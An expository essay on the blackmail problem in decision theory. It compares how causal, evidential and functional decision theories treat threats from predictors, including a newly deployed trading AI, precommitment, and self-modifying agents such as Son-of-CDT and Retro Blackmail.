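# Blackmail by a predictor: should an agent that could never precommit pay?

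## The blackmail problem and the agent with no chance to prepare

Blackmail by a predictor is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when unsure of the results. A threatener predicts how her target would respond to a threat, and makes it only if she expects him to pay. Once she has made the threat, paying is better for the target than suffering the harm, but she made it because he was ready to pay.

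Suppose a company switches on a new AI system to trade on the stock market, and the first message the system reads is a threat. The sender has planted a virus that will crash the market tomorrow, at great cost to both her and the system, unless the system wires her a large sum today. She got hold of the system's source code last week and planted the virus because she concluded from studying the code that the system would pay. People who had worried about blackmail for years might have sworn never to pay, or put their money out of their own reach. The system has existed for less than a second and has done neither. Should it pay?

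The virus and the stolen code come from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of advanced AI. The paper's trading system is established and already rich. Making it brand new means it never had a chance to prepare.

### Newcomb's problem and what a predictor is

Predictors entered decision theory through Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Nothing she does now can change what the box contains.

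In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box usually find $1 million in it, which seems a very good reason to take only that box. But the money is already there or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Neal (2026), who would take both boxes, notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of argument have not produced a consensus. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds the same lack of agreement about problems with accurate predictors in general.

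Neal assumes only that the predictor belongs to the physical world. It does not look into the future, and no influence runs backwards in time. The problem therefore can't be dismissed for requiring a supernatural being. The predictor could rely on crude statistics. If most graduate students in philosophy take both boxes, a predictor who knows only that someone is such a student can predict her choice better than chance.

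The predictor's record doesn't have to be nearly perfect, either. Let R be the probability that a forecast is correct, whether a person takes one box or two. One-boxers then receive R × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxers receive $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxers receive more once R exceeds 0.5005, so the two arguments conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Soares and Fallenstein call it a misconception that such problems require a perfect predictor, and give the example of programmers who know their own AI system well enough to foresee its choice 90% of the time. A separate question is how much weight an agent should give an imperfect forecast in its reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, tentatively suggests that an agent should treat an exact copy's choice as fully under its own control,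 and a rough model's choice as much less so.

A predictor is someone who forecasts what an agent will do, with high but not necessarily perfect accuracy, and acts on the forecast. AI systems are natural targets for predictors because, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*, computer programs are easier to copy than brains and their behaviour is often easier to predict.

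### Mechanical Blackmail

The clearest version of the threat is a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, only the payment can stop it. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received a letter from the program explaining all this.

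Three quantities describe the case. The demand, D, is what the agent loses by paying. The loss, L, is what it loses by refusing after it receives the threat. The threatener's cost, C, is what she loses if the agent refuses and the harm follows. L has to be larger than D, or nobody would consider paying. The table compares Mechanical Blackmail with the stock-market case. It treats Soares and Fallenstein's $150 million as the exact damage to each side, though they give that figure as the minimum damage from the virus.

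| Outcome | Mechanical Blackmail: agent | Mechanical Blackmail: threatener | Stock-market virus: agent | Stock-market virus: threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, agent pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Threat, agent refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$150 million | −$150 million |

Punishing a victim who resists usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim can hope that the threatener will not follow through. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, treats this as the threatener's main difficulty. In Ellsberg's game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. Mechanical Blackmail removes the victim's hope by using a program that nobody can stop. Once the letter has gone out, the blackmailer has no decision left to make, so the agent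 has no bluff to call.

Her one decision is whether to start the program, and it is easy to work out when that pays. Let p be the probability, by her lights, that the agent will pay if threatened. She gains D with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Starting the program beats leaving the agent alone when

pD − (1 − p)C > 0, that is, when p > C/(C + D).

In Mechanical Blackmail the threshold is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999, so the blackmailer must be almost certain that the agent will pay. With the stock-market figures it is 150/250, or 0.6, which is not much above even odds. The formula assumes a threatener who cares only about the average payoff. Soares and Fallenstein make their researcher very averse to risk, so she would require a probability above 0.6. The formula doesn't include L, the size of the harm to the agent, because that matters to the threatener only so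 far as it makes the agent more likely to pay.

The gap between 0.999 and 0.6 is clearer as odds. The first blackmailer needs odds of payment better than 1,000 to 1, and the second needs 1.5 to 1. If both use a forecasting method that is right 99% of the time, for payers and refusers alike, a forecast of "will pay" multiplies their initial odds by 99. The second blackmailer can then act on the forecast even if she began by thinking that only one target in fifty would pay. The first can act on it only if she already thought that more than ten targets in eleven would. So a forecaster as good as the one in many versions of Newcomb's problem may still be too unreliable to make Mechanical Blackmail worth the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by making their blackmailer a perfect predictor, at least to begin with.

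### Acts, policies and precommitments

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value. They disagree about which probabilities to use and what exactly the agent is choosing.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, given what it has observed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on being performed, so an act can matter as evidence for a state of affairs it does not cause. In Sjölander's statistical terms, EDT evaluates an act by how well things go among those who perform it, while CDT evaluates it by how well things would go if an outside intervention set the act.

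In Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, an agent following EDT expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking two, so it takes one. An agent following CDT holds fixed its probability that the million is there, whatever that probability is, and so expects $1,000 more from taking two. The blackmail problem is more complicated because the letter, unlike the opaque box, shows the agent what the predictor forecast.

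A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Mechanical Blackmail, the policies that matter are "pay if a letter comes" and "refuse if a letter comes". Against a perfect predictor, the policy of paying costs $1,000 because the letter comes, and the policy of refusing costs nothing because it doesn't. But once a letter has arrived, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, even though refusing is the better policy.

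A precommitment is a step, taken before the choice, that makes a later action certain or penalizes the agent for departing from it. Ellsberg's lecture describes both kinds as techniques for threateners, who can bind themselves irrevocably or put up something they forfeit if they back down. Victims can use the same techniques.

### Before the predictor looks, after she looks, or never

Whether a precommitment can help depends on when the agent gets its chance to make one.

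Sometimes the agent can bind itself before the predictor examines it. Suppose it signs an enforceable contract to hand over everything it owns if it ever pays a blackmailer. The predictor reads the contract, predicts that the agent will refuse to pay, and leaves. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI could similarly publicly change its own goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad by its own standards, and that blackmailers who believed the change was real would probably leave it alone.

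The theories agree when the agent can precommit. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, agents following CDT or EDT would pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse. An unbound agent of either kind expects to receive the letter and lose $1,000, while a bound one expects no letter, so against a perfect predictor binding is worth any fee below $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) finds something odd in a rational agent paying to have fewer options, but the recommendation itself is hardly disputed.

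The chance to precommit may also come late, after the predictor has inspected the agent but before she has acted. She already has a copy of its source code, which the agent can no longer change. Binding itself could still be correlated with a better outcome if she could tell from the code that the agent would do so at this point, but it is much less clear that a causal reasoner has any motive to do it. Soares and Fallenstein call this sort of threat retro blackmail.

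Some agents never get a chance to precommit, and the newly switched-on trading system is one of them. The predictor examined its code before it ran, and the virus was in place before the system could think. Its first opportunity to consider blackmail comes when it must decide whether to pay.

If the predictor never makes mistakes, every system that receives the threat will pay, so it is hard to see what purpose advice could serve. This problem goes away if we assume she has a small error rate. A system that receives the threat is then either a payer she read correctly or a refuser she misread, and it will find out which by deciding whether to pay.

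The question is also about what the system should do now, not what the company should have built earlier. On the earlier choice, the theories again largely agree. Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT itself favours building agents that refuse, although it recommends paying once an agent faces the virus. But the company did not settle the matter in advance. It built a system that thinks problems through as they come up, so the system now has to decide whether to pay.

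The question is whether an agent that has received the threat, and never had a chance to precommit, should pay or refuse and take the loss.

The agreement that the agent would have done well to bind itself to refuse doesn't settle whether it should refuse now, because binding early and refusing now are different acts with different effects. Signing the contract before the predictor arrives causes her to go away, which is the only reason a causal reasoner values signing it. Once the program has started, it is too late to make her go away, and refusing causes the publication of the secret and the loss of $1,000,000. Someone can therefore consistently hold that the agent should have bound itself if it could, and that since it couldn't, it should pay.

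Getting from one claim to the other requires a further principle. Yudkowsky and Soares state that if precommitting to something is rational, then predictably behaving as though one had precommitted is rational too. Their functional decision theory is built to satisfy this principle, as is the older updateless decision theory. Others reject it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself today not to make a choice that will be rational tomorrow.

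The principle is somewhat plausible, since a contract deters blackmailers only by letting them foresee a refusal. But it depends heavily on the word "predictably". An agent with a contract has given the predictor something to read. The new trading system has given her nothing except the code it started with, which it did not write and which she finished reading before it ran. For refusing now to be worth $1,000,000, or $150 million, what she found in that code must be connected to what the system is about to decide, in a way that a rational agent is entitled to count in favour of refusing.

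## What causal and evidential decision theory recommend once the threat has arrived

Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay once the letter has arrived. This agreement needs explaining, because the two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. Neither calculation uses the forecast that led to the letter, which also needs explaining.

### The two formulas

Let V be the value to the agent of what happens, x what it has observed, and a an act it could perform. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly simplified, each theory recommends the act that maximizes one of these quantities:

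EDT: E(V | observation = x, act = a)

CDT: E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))

E stands for expected value and the vertical bar for "given". The formulas differ only in "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Under EDT, the agent supposes it has learned that it performs *a* and revises every belief this bears on, including its beliefs about the past. Under CDT, it sets the act to *a* in its model of the world, recalculates whatever the act would cause, and leaves everything else unchanged. EDT treats the act like a low barometer reading, which is evidence of a storm, while CDT treats it like pushing the needle down by hand, which is not.

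Both expectations come from the agent's own model of the world. Sjölander gives that model a separate variable in the formulas because the model may be wrong. In the cases below, the agent understands its situation correctly.

### Mechanical Blackmail after the letter

In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent observes the letter, which establishes that the program is running. If the agent then pays, the program stops and the agent loses $1,000; if the agent refuses, the program publishes and the agent loses $1,000,000. These losses are the same whether we condition on the act, as evidential decision theory does, or intervene on it, as causal decision theory does, because the program is running in either case and payment causes it to stop. Both theories therefore compare −D with −L, regardless of the predictor's accuracy, and recommend paying, which is better by $999,000.

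EDT recommends paying here, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act is evidence about what the opaque box contains. Here the agent has already learned the corresponding fact from the blackmail letter, so the act provides no further evidence about it. EDT likewise recommends taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that can see the million expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one.

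CDT and EDT disagree again if the agent must choose before seeing the letter. Suppose it has to leave its bank a standing instruction before it opens its post, and the blackmailer has already predicted which instruction it will leave. EDT recommends refusing, because an instruction to refuse is a sign that no program exists and costs nothing, while an instruction to pay is a sign that the program is running and costs $1,000. CDT recommends paying, because it holds fixed the probability q that the program is already running, so the expected loss is $1,000 × q from paying and $1,000,000 × q from refusing.

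A perfect predictor creates a technical difficulty for EDT. An agent that knows the predictor never errs should be certain, after receiving the letter, that it will pay. Refusing then has probability zero, so its expected utility is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula excludes such acts, which leaves paying as the only option. Any error rate above zero removes the difficulty.

CDT can evaluate refusal even against a perfect predictor, because an intervention sets the act regardless of how probable it was. But in the scenario CDT evaluates, the perfect predictor has made a wrong prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the basic flaw in causal reasoning about predictors.

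These verdicts also assume that the agent knows the letter is real. A predictor might make her forecast by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent would read the same letter and have the same thoughts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies causal reasoners that consider whether they are in such a simulation. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated expects $499,500 more from taking one box than from taking both, because a simulated choice of one box causes the predictor to fill it.

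The same doubt has a less dependable effect on blackmail, where it allows a causal reasoner to refuse but doesn't oblige it to. Suppose the agent gives even odds to being the simulation and cares what happens to the original. If it expects the original to pay, refusing saves $1,000 if it is the simulation but costs an extra $999,000 if it is the original, so it pays. If it expects the original to refuse, refusing prevents a loss of $1,000,000 if it is the simulation, which narrowly outweighs the extra $999,000 that refusing costs if it is the original, so it refuses.

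### The price of a binding device

Before the blackmailer has examined it, the same agent would spend money to make itself refuse. Without a binding device it will pay if a threat comes. A threat comes with probability h, the hit rate, so the agent loses hD on average. With the device it will refuse, and the blackmailer threatens it only by mistake, with probability e, the error rate. Its average loss is then eL. The device is therefore worth up to

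hD − eL.

With h = 1 and e = 0, this gives $1,000, the value of binding against the perfect predictor in Mechanical Blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. An agent with the device then loses $900 on average, so the device is worth only $100. At an error rate of 0.001 the device is worth nothing, and at higher rates the agent does better to stay unbound and pay.

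| Error rate e (with h = 1) | Value of the device, Mechanical Blackmail | Value of the device, stock-market virus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| 0.0009 | $100 | $99.865 million |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 | $98.5 million |
| 0.1 | −$99,000 | $85 million |

In Mechanical Blackmail the loss is a thousand times the demand, so the device becomes worthless if the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a thousand. With the virus the loss is only one and a half times the demand, so the device is worth buying until the threatener wrongly threatens two refusers in three. The device is also worth less if the blackmailer overlooks some of the agents that would pay. If he overlooks half of them in Mechanical Blackmail, the device is worth at most $500, and it becomes worthless once he wrongly threatens one refuser in 2,000.

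CDT and EDT agents would pay the same amount for a commitment device because it works through ordinary causation, with the blackmailer seeing it and staying away. But a CDT agent would pay that amount only before the prediction is made. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on a person's DNA at birth. CDT would not recommend committing to one box at any time in that person's life.

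### Why the verdict changes when the preferences do not

An agent that spends $1,000 on Monday to make itself refuse blackmailers, and would gladly wire money to one on Friday, ranks the outcomes in the same order all week. It likes best to receive no threat, then to pay, and least of all to refuse and suffer the harm. Its preferences haven't changed, unlike those of someone who gives up smoking in the morning and wants a cigarette after dinner.

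On Monday, the probability of a threat is h if the agent doesn't have the device and e if it does. Once the letter has arrived, the probability is 1 either way. Putting h = 1 and e = 1 into the formula gives D − L = −$999,000. So the agent that would have paid up to $1,000 for the device on Monday should now be willing to pay up to $999,000 to get rid of it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in the agent's "optimization target", meaning its preferences and its way of working out what would happen under each act. A causal reasoner works out the consequences afresh at each moment, and the blackmailer's decision is a consequence of what the agent does on Monday but not of what it does on Friday. On Monday, CDT recommends preventing the drift, and the device is a way to do that.

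By itself, none of this counts against causal decision theory (CDT). Schwarz, who uses blackmail as an example, calls it standard lore that being irrational is sometimes better for an agent. The case is harder when the agent had no precommitment device to buy. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads agents to it only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. The newly switched-on trading system could not bind itself, so if the 2004 defence is right, the money it loses by paying does not count against CDT.

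### Counterfactual Blackmail

In Counterfactual Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's stock-market case, the blackmailer is an AI researcher who has a reputation for honesty and forecasts perfectly once she has a system's source code. After she has planted the virus, CDT recommends paying because this saves at least $50 million, and the EDT formula gives the same answer.

The researcher can also easily forecast the program's choice from its source code. If she finds that the program maximizes either formula, she knows it will pay whenever D is smaller than L, without having to follow the rest of its reasoning.

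Both theories recommend paying any demand smaller than the threatened harm, so the researcher could ask for $149 million and get it. In Mechanical Blackmail, a demand for $999,000 would succeed as surely as a demand for $1,000. It would also be safer for the blackmailer, because the probability of payment she needs, C/(C + D), would fall from about 0.999 to just over 0.5. An agent that transparently follows CDT or EDT therefore attracts demands close to the full harm, which makes a binding device correspondingly more valuable to it.

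Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends paying for a chance to precommit when an agent's source code is about to be stolen. With the original demand, that chance is worth up to $100 million. Once the virus is in place, CDT recommends paying the researcher that $100 million.

### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case, Evidential Blackmail, on which the two theories disagree. The trading system has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message in only two situations: when there is no scandal and the system would pay, or when there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message asks for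 the money and explains all this, without revealing which situation holds.

Later versions replace the scandal with termites in a house and are called XOR Blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

EDT recommends paying. If the system receives the message and pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it receives the message and refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does not cause or prevent a scandal. The probability of a scandal once the message has arrived, q, is therefore the same for both acts. In millions of dollars, the expected loss is 100 + 150q from paying and 150q from refusing.

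The two policies have very different average costs:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, −$100 million | No message, −$150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the message comes | No message, $0 | Message comes, −$150 million | $0.6 million |

A system that pays suffers as many scandals as one that refuses. Its willingness to pay means only that the message arrives when there is no scandal, which is nearly always, and it pays $100 million each time. Before any message arrives, an agent using EDT would itself value a device that forces it to refuse at $99.6 million. An agent using causal decision theory doesn't need the device because it refuses anyway.

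*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) makes a similar calculation for the termite case, with a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000. It counts a $1,000 loss for the paying policy whether or not the house has termites. This slightly overstates the policy's cost against a perfect predictor, since a payer with termites never gets the letter. After correcting for this, refusing is still better by $1,000 times the probability that the house has no termites.

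Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a common defense of EDT fails in this case. The defense is that an agent that knows its own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from its act, so the troublesome correlation disappears. Suppose the system is nearly certain that it will pay. When it receives the message, it should be nearly certain that there is no scandal. But if it refuses, there is still a scandal, because the researcher chose when to send the message to make that true. The system therefore pays $100 million even though it is already almost sure that there is no scandal.

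David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and XOR Blackmail seems to fit the complaint. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rely on Newcomb's problem, and they offer a new case that they consider better than earlier counterexamples.

The averages in the table are a weaker objection to paying than they might seem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns that for almost any two decision theories, someone can construct cases where one does better on average. A defender of EDT can also point out that, among systems that have received the message, all those that pay escape the scandal and all those that refuse suffer it. The better objection is that the scandal has either already happened or not, and paying $100 million can't change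 that.

That objection to paying is not a reason to refuse a real threat. In *termite dilemma*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky says he would not call the XOR case blackmail in the usual sense, and the letter in his version states that the sender did not put the termites there. In the virus case, the researcher planted the virus and a payment stops it. A causal reasoner that ignores her message about the scandal will still wire her $100 million, because here the money prevents a larger loss.

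A policy of refusing to pay over the scandal leaves the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, whereas a policy of refusing to pay over the virus would have kept the researcher from planting it. The case for refusing a real threat rests on this deterrent effect, which CDT gives no weight once the virus is in place.

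## Why the ability to rewrite itself does not protect a causal reasoner

An AI that can edit its own code can commit to not paying a blackmailer without a contract or other binding device, by deleting whatever part of itself would pay. CDT recommends doing this ahead of time, since the change is worth up to $100 million in the stock-market case. A capable system might therefore notice how badly causal reasoning does against predictors and repair itself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft guide that argues for a rival theory, says that a sufficiently advanced AI would use CDT for less than 500 milliseconds.

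Soares and Fallenstein examined whether a causal reasoner could protect itself by rewriting its own code, since programmers could then leave decision theory to the machine. They concluded that it would rewrite itself, but that the new version would still pay anyone who had relied on its old code in deciding to threaten it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The problem arises even without blackmail, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Soares and Fallenstein make the players a deterministic program and its exact copy, so both must make the same choice. An agent following CDT still defects. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so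 defecting is better by 1 for any p.

The program now gets two chances to change its own decision procedure, one before the copying and one after.

| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Become a cooperator, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1 |
| 2 | Someone copies the agent | No decision to make |
| 3 | Each copy may rewrite itself | If still using CDT, change nothing, for 2p + 1 instead of 2p |
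| 4 | The copies play | If still using CDT, defect |

At time 1 there is only one program, and whatever it writes into itself will end up in both players, so rewriting itself to cooperate causes both to cooperate. By time 3 there are two programs, and an edit to one has no effect on the other. They are still identical, though, so they will make the same decision about whether to rewrite themselves. Either both become cooperators and get 2 each, or neither does and they get 1 each. These are the same two outcomes the agent faced at time 1, and its preferences between them haven't changed. CDT recommends the rewrite at time 1 but rejects it at time 3 because the agent's edit can no longer change the other player.

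To keep the benefit of cooperating, the rewrite at time 1 also has to stop the agent from using CDT for decisions about its own code. Suppose the agent only added an instruction to cooperate at time 4 and left its other decisions to CDT. At time 3 it would calculate that deleting the instruction brings 1 more whatever the copy does, and it would delete it.

### The agent that CDT builds

Soares and Fallenstein write that, at time t, CDT recommends that the agent turn itself into one that will always do what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at t. The new agent does well in every predictor problem that begins after t, but it does as badly as the old one in problems that began before t.

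Logical decision theorists, who hold that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm, call this new agent Son-of-CDT. Arbital's example is a causal reasoner that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and expects to face Newcomb's problem later that morning. Suppose one predictor scans the agent at 8 and another scanned it at 6. The earlier scan is no less informative, because that predictor can work out how the agent will rewrite itself at 7 and what the new version will do. Yet the new version takes one box if the predictor scanned it at 8 and both boxes if the predictor scanned it at 6. If both predictors are accurate, it gets $1,000,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

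When the agent rewrites itself at 7, it deliberately adds an exception for predictors who scanned it earlier. It believes that nothing it writes now affects what such a predictor has put or will put in the opaque box, so taking both boxes gains it an extra $1,000. For the same reason, in a prisoner's dilemma it would cooperate with a clone made after 7 and defect against one made before.

A predictor who copied the code at 6 and studied it at 9 would still be working from a text that the change at 7 did not affect, so the time of the prediction doesn't strictly matter. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the new agent asks whether a predictor's knowledge of it is a causal result of the moment when the original CDT agent wrote its code. Any agents it creates will ask about that same moment, because it has no reason to change the rule for them. From the standpoint it adopted at 7, an earlier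 cut-off would give up $1,000 for nothing, and a later one would throw away influence it already has.

This description assumes that other people respond only to what the agent does. Arbital also imagines a predictor who fills the opaque box only for agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. A causal reasoner that expected to meet only this predictor would have a reason to turn itself into an alphabetical chooser. So what a causal reasoner turns itself into depends on the problems it expects. But whatever it expects in the future, it has no reason to give up the $1,000 it thinks it can collect from someone who scanned it at 6.

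### Retro Blackmail

Someone who has the agent's old code can exploit this gap. Retro Blackmail involves the same sums of money as the stock-market case and proceeds as follows:

1. An AI researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher, who knows about this chance, works out from the original code whether the agent has taken it and whether it would now pay. She plants the virus only if she is confident that it would.
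4. If she has planted the virus, the agent either pays her $100 million or refuses, and then each of them loses $150 million.

The change the agent is considering is a patch that would make it refuse. It can install the patch before the researcher decides anything, which sounds early enough. But she never looks at the patched code. She follows the original program through step 2, in her head or in a simulation, and sees whether that program installs the patch. Call the program as she follows it the predicted copy. A causal reasoner treats the predicted copy's choice as a fact that its own choice can't affect, and so it faces this table, in millions of dollars:

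| | Predicted copy adopts the patch | Predicted copy does not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent adopts the patch** | No virus: 0 | Virus, agent refuses: −150 |
| **Agent does not adopt it** | No virus: 0 | Virus, agent pays: −100 |

If the predicted copy adopts the patch, the researcher stays away whatever the agent does, and the agent's own patch changes nothing. If the predicted copy doesn't adopt it, the virus comes and the patch raises the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. Let s be the probability, in the agent's eyes, that the copy adopts the patch. The patch then has an expected cost of

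$50 million × (1 − s),

which is never negative. A causal reasoner never has a positive reason to install it.

A perfect predictor makes two of the table's four cells impossible, because the predicted copy does whatever the agent does. Either both adopt the patch and the agent loses nothing, or neither does and it loses $100 million. The patch is therefore worth $100 million when only the two possible cells are compared. Soares and Fallenstein think it is clear that the agent should install it while it has the chance.

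They add in a footnote that the agent might pay $49 million to keep the patch off. Suppose the agent's owners have scheduled the patch as an automatic update and will cancel it for a fee. How much the agent would pay depends on s. An agent that knows it is a causal reasoner, and knows what causal reasoners conclude about the patch, can consistently be certain that the predicted copy won't adopt it. Then s is 0, the patch costs the full $50 million, and any smaller fee is worth paying. So the agent pays $49 million to its owners and $100 million to the researcher, and by its own reckoning is $1 million better off than with the update. An agent that accepted the update would have lost no money. If paying the fee is a mistake, nothing happens to correct it, because the researcher studies a program that would spend $49 million to stay unpatched, plants her virus, and so confirms the belief that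 led the agent to pay.

The opposite belief is also self-confirming. If the agent is certain that the copy will adopt the patch, then s is 1, the patch costs nothing, and the agent may as well install it. The copy then does the same and the researcher stays away. But even a one-in-a-million doubt gives the patch an expected cost of $50, and a causal reasoner won't pay that for something it thinks has no benefits.

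An evidential reasoner would adopt the patch at this stage. It hasn't yet learned whether there will be a virus, and adopting the patch is strong evidence that the predicted copy adopts it too, so it expects to lose nothing if it adopts the patch and $100 million if it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein still consider EDT unstable under self-modification. An evidential reasoner that hasn't installed the patch when the researcher's message arrives will pay, as a causal one will.

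Installing the patch sooner wouldn't help the causal reasoner. Even if it had patched itself a year before the theft, the researcher could take the original code from an old backup. Her forecast would then start from the unpatched program, however often the agent had rewritten itself since, and the table would come out the same. Soares and Fallenstein's causal reasoner therefore turns down the patch even before any theft, when it only expects that one may happen.

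Rewriting itself would help the agent if it could get the researcher to read the new code before she decided. That would be an ordinary precommitment, and CDT would recommend installing the patch and sending her the proof. A researcher whose forecasts sometimes fail should want to see the proof, since she loses $150 million if she threatens an agent that has secretly become a refuser. The argument from Retro Blackmail is therefore strongest when the agent can't reach her in time, or when she trusts her forecast so completely that she sees no need to check.

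### Whether it is really too late

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the causal reasoner wrongly concludes that it is too late to influence the forecast. The researcher is using the stolen code to work out what the program does when it has the chance to install the patch. The program has that chance now, and she is following the same reasoning that it uses to decide. If that reasoning leads the program to install the patch, it also leads her to predict that it will.

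A defender of CDT can answer that the copy's choice is outside the agent's control. The researcher bases her forecast on the old code, and editing the running system won't change her copy of it. If a technician installs the patch on an unforeseeable whim, the researcher still forecasts payment and plants the virus, and the patch leaves the agent $50 million worse off. Soares and Fallenstein accept the parallel point about the copied prisoners, that anyone who can reprogram one player after the copying should make it defect.

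The two sides agree about the technician but disagree about whether the agent should evaluate its own decision to install the patch as if a technician had made it. The defender says it should, because the same edit to the same machine has the same effects whoever makes it. The critic replies that the technician's whim was nowhere in the code the researcher read, whereas the agent's decision follows from that code. The critic is right about this difference, and it explains why the researcher foresees the agent's edit and misses the technician's. But her ability to foresee a choice does not show that the choice causes her forecast, or that an agent should decide as though it did. The ability to rewrite code does not help to show either.

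James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, gives the causal reasoner's answer to a fictional character called Rachel, in a book passage that Arbital quotes. Rachel took the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, while her friend Irene left it and got rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who leaves the money. But she is then wishing for the options that Irene had, and nothing she does now can change the kind of person she was when the psychologist examined her. An agent in Retro Blackmail can likewise wish that its original code had been a refuser's. If it installed the patch now, it would have a refuser's code but still face the threat that a payer attracts.

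Arbital replies that Rachel is settling what kind of person she is as she reasons. She takes both boxes because she believes she has no power over her type, and that belief is part of what makes her the type who takes both. The reply has some force against an agent whose nature consists only of its current reasoning, but less against a person, whom a psychologist might have classified from her upbringing or her face.

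Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT on other grounds. They expect the correct theory of choice to endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. Passing this test can't be sufficient, since Arbital points out that a theory of always choosing the alphabetically first option would pass, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal". The test also fails to detect the problem with blackmail. CDT fails it for future dilemmas, where the agent rewrites itself and comes to no harm. CDT passes it when a threat is based on the agent's old code, because it recommends that the agent keep reasoning causally, and these are exactly the cases where the agent stays open to blackmail.

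### An agent with no earlier moment

The protection CDT provides begins at t, when the causal reasoner rewrites itself, so it should do this as early as it can. The earliest possible t is the moment the program first runs, but its original code is older than that. The newly switched-on trading system therefore can't protect itself, by rewriting its code, from someone who read the original last week.

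The system is also worse off than the agent in Retro Blackmail, because the virus is already in place. Only the right-hand column of the table still applies, and a patch that covered the present threat would cost $50 million for certain. The system could still rewrite itself in its first instant to refuse anyone who reads its code from then on, and CDT would recommend this if the system expected such people to appear. It would then be committed to refusing future blackmail, but it would still pay the researcher $100 million.

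A causal reasoner does have one ordinary reason to refuse her. Its refusal might become known and lead people planning similar threats to give up. Refusing costs the system an extra $50 million now, which would be worthwhile if it prevented even one later demand for $100 million. This argument from reputation needs no special theory of prediction. It fails if the threat is the only one the system will ever face, or if nobody else will hear of its answer.

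### What the designer should build

The company that wrote the system, unlike the system itself, could act before the researcher read the code. What its programmers wrote would later cause her forecast, so CDT recommends that they build a system that refuses to pay.

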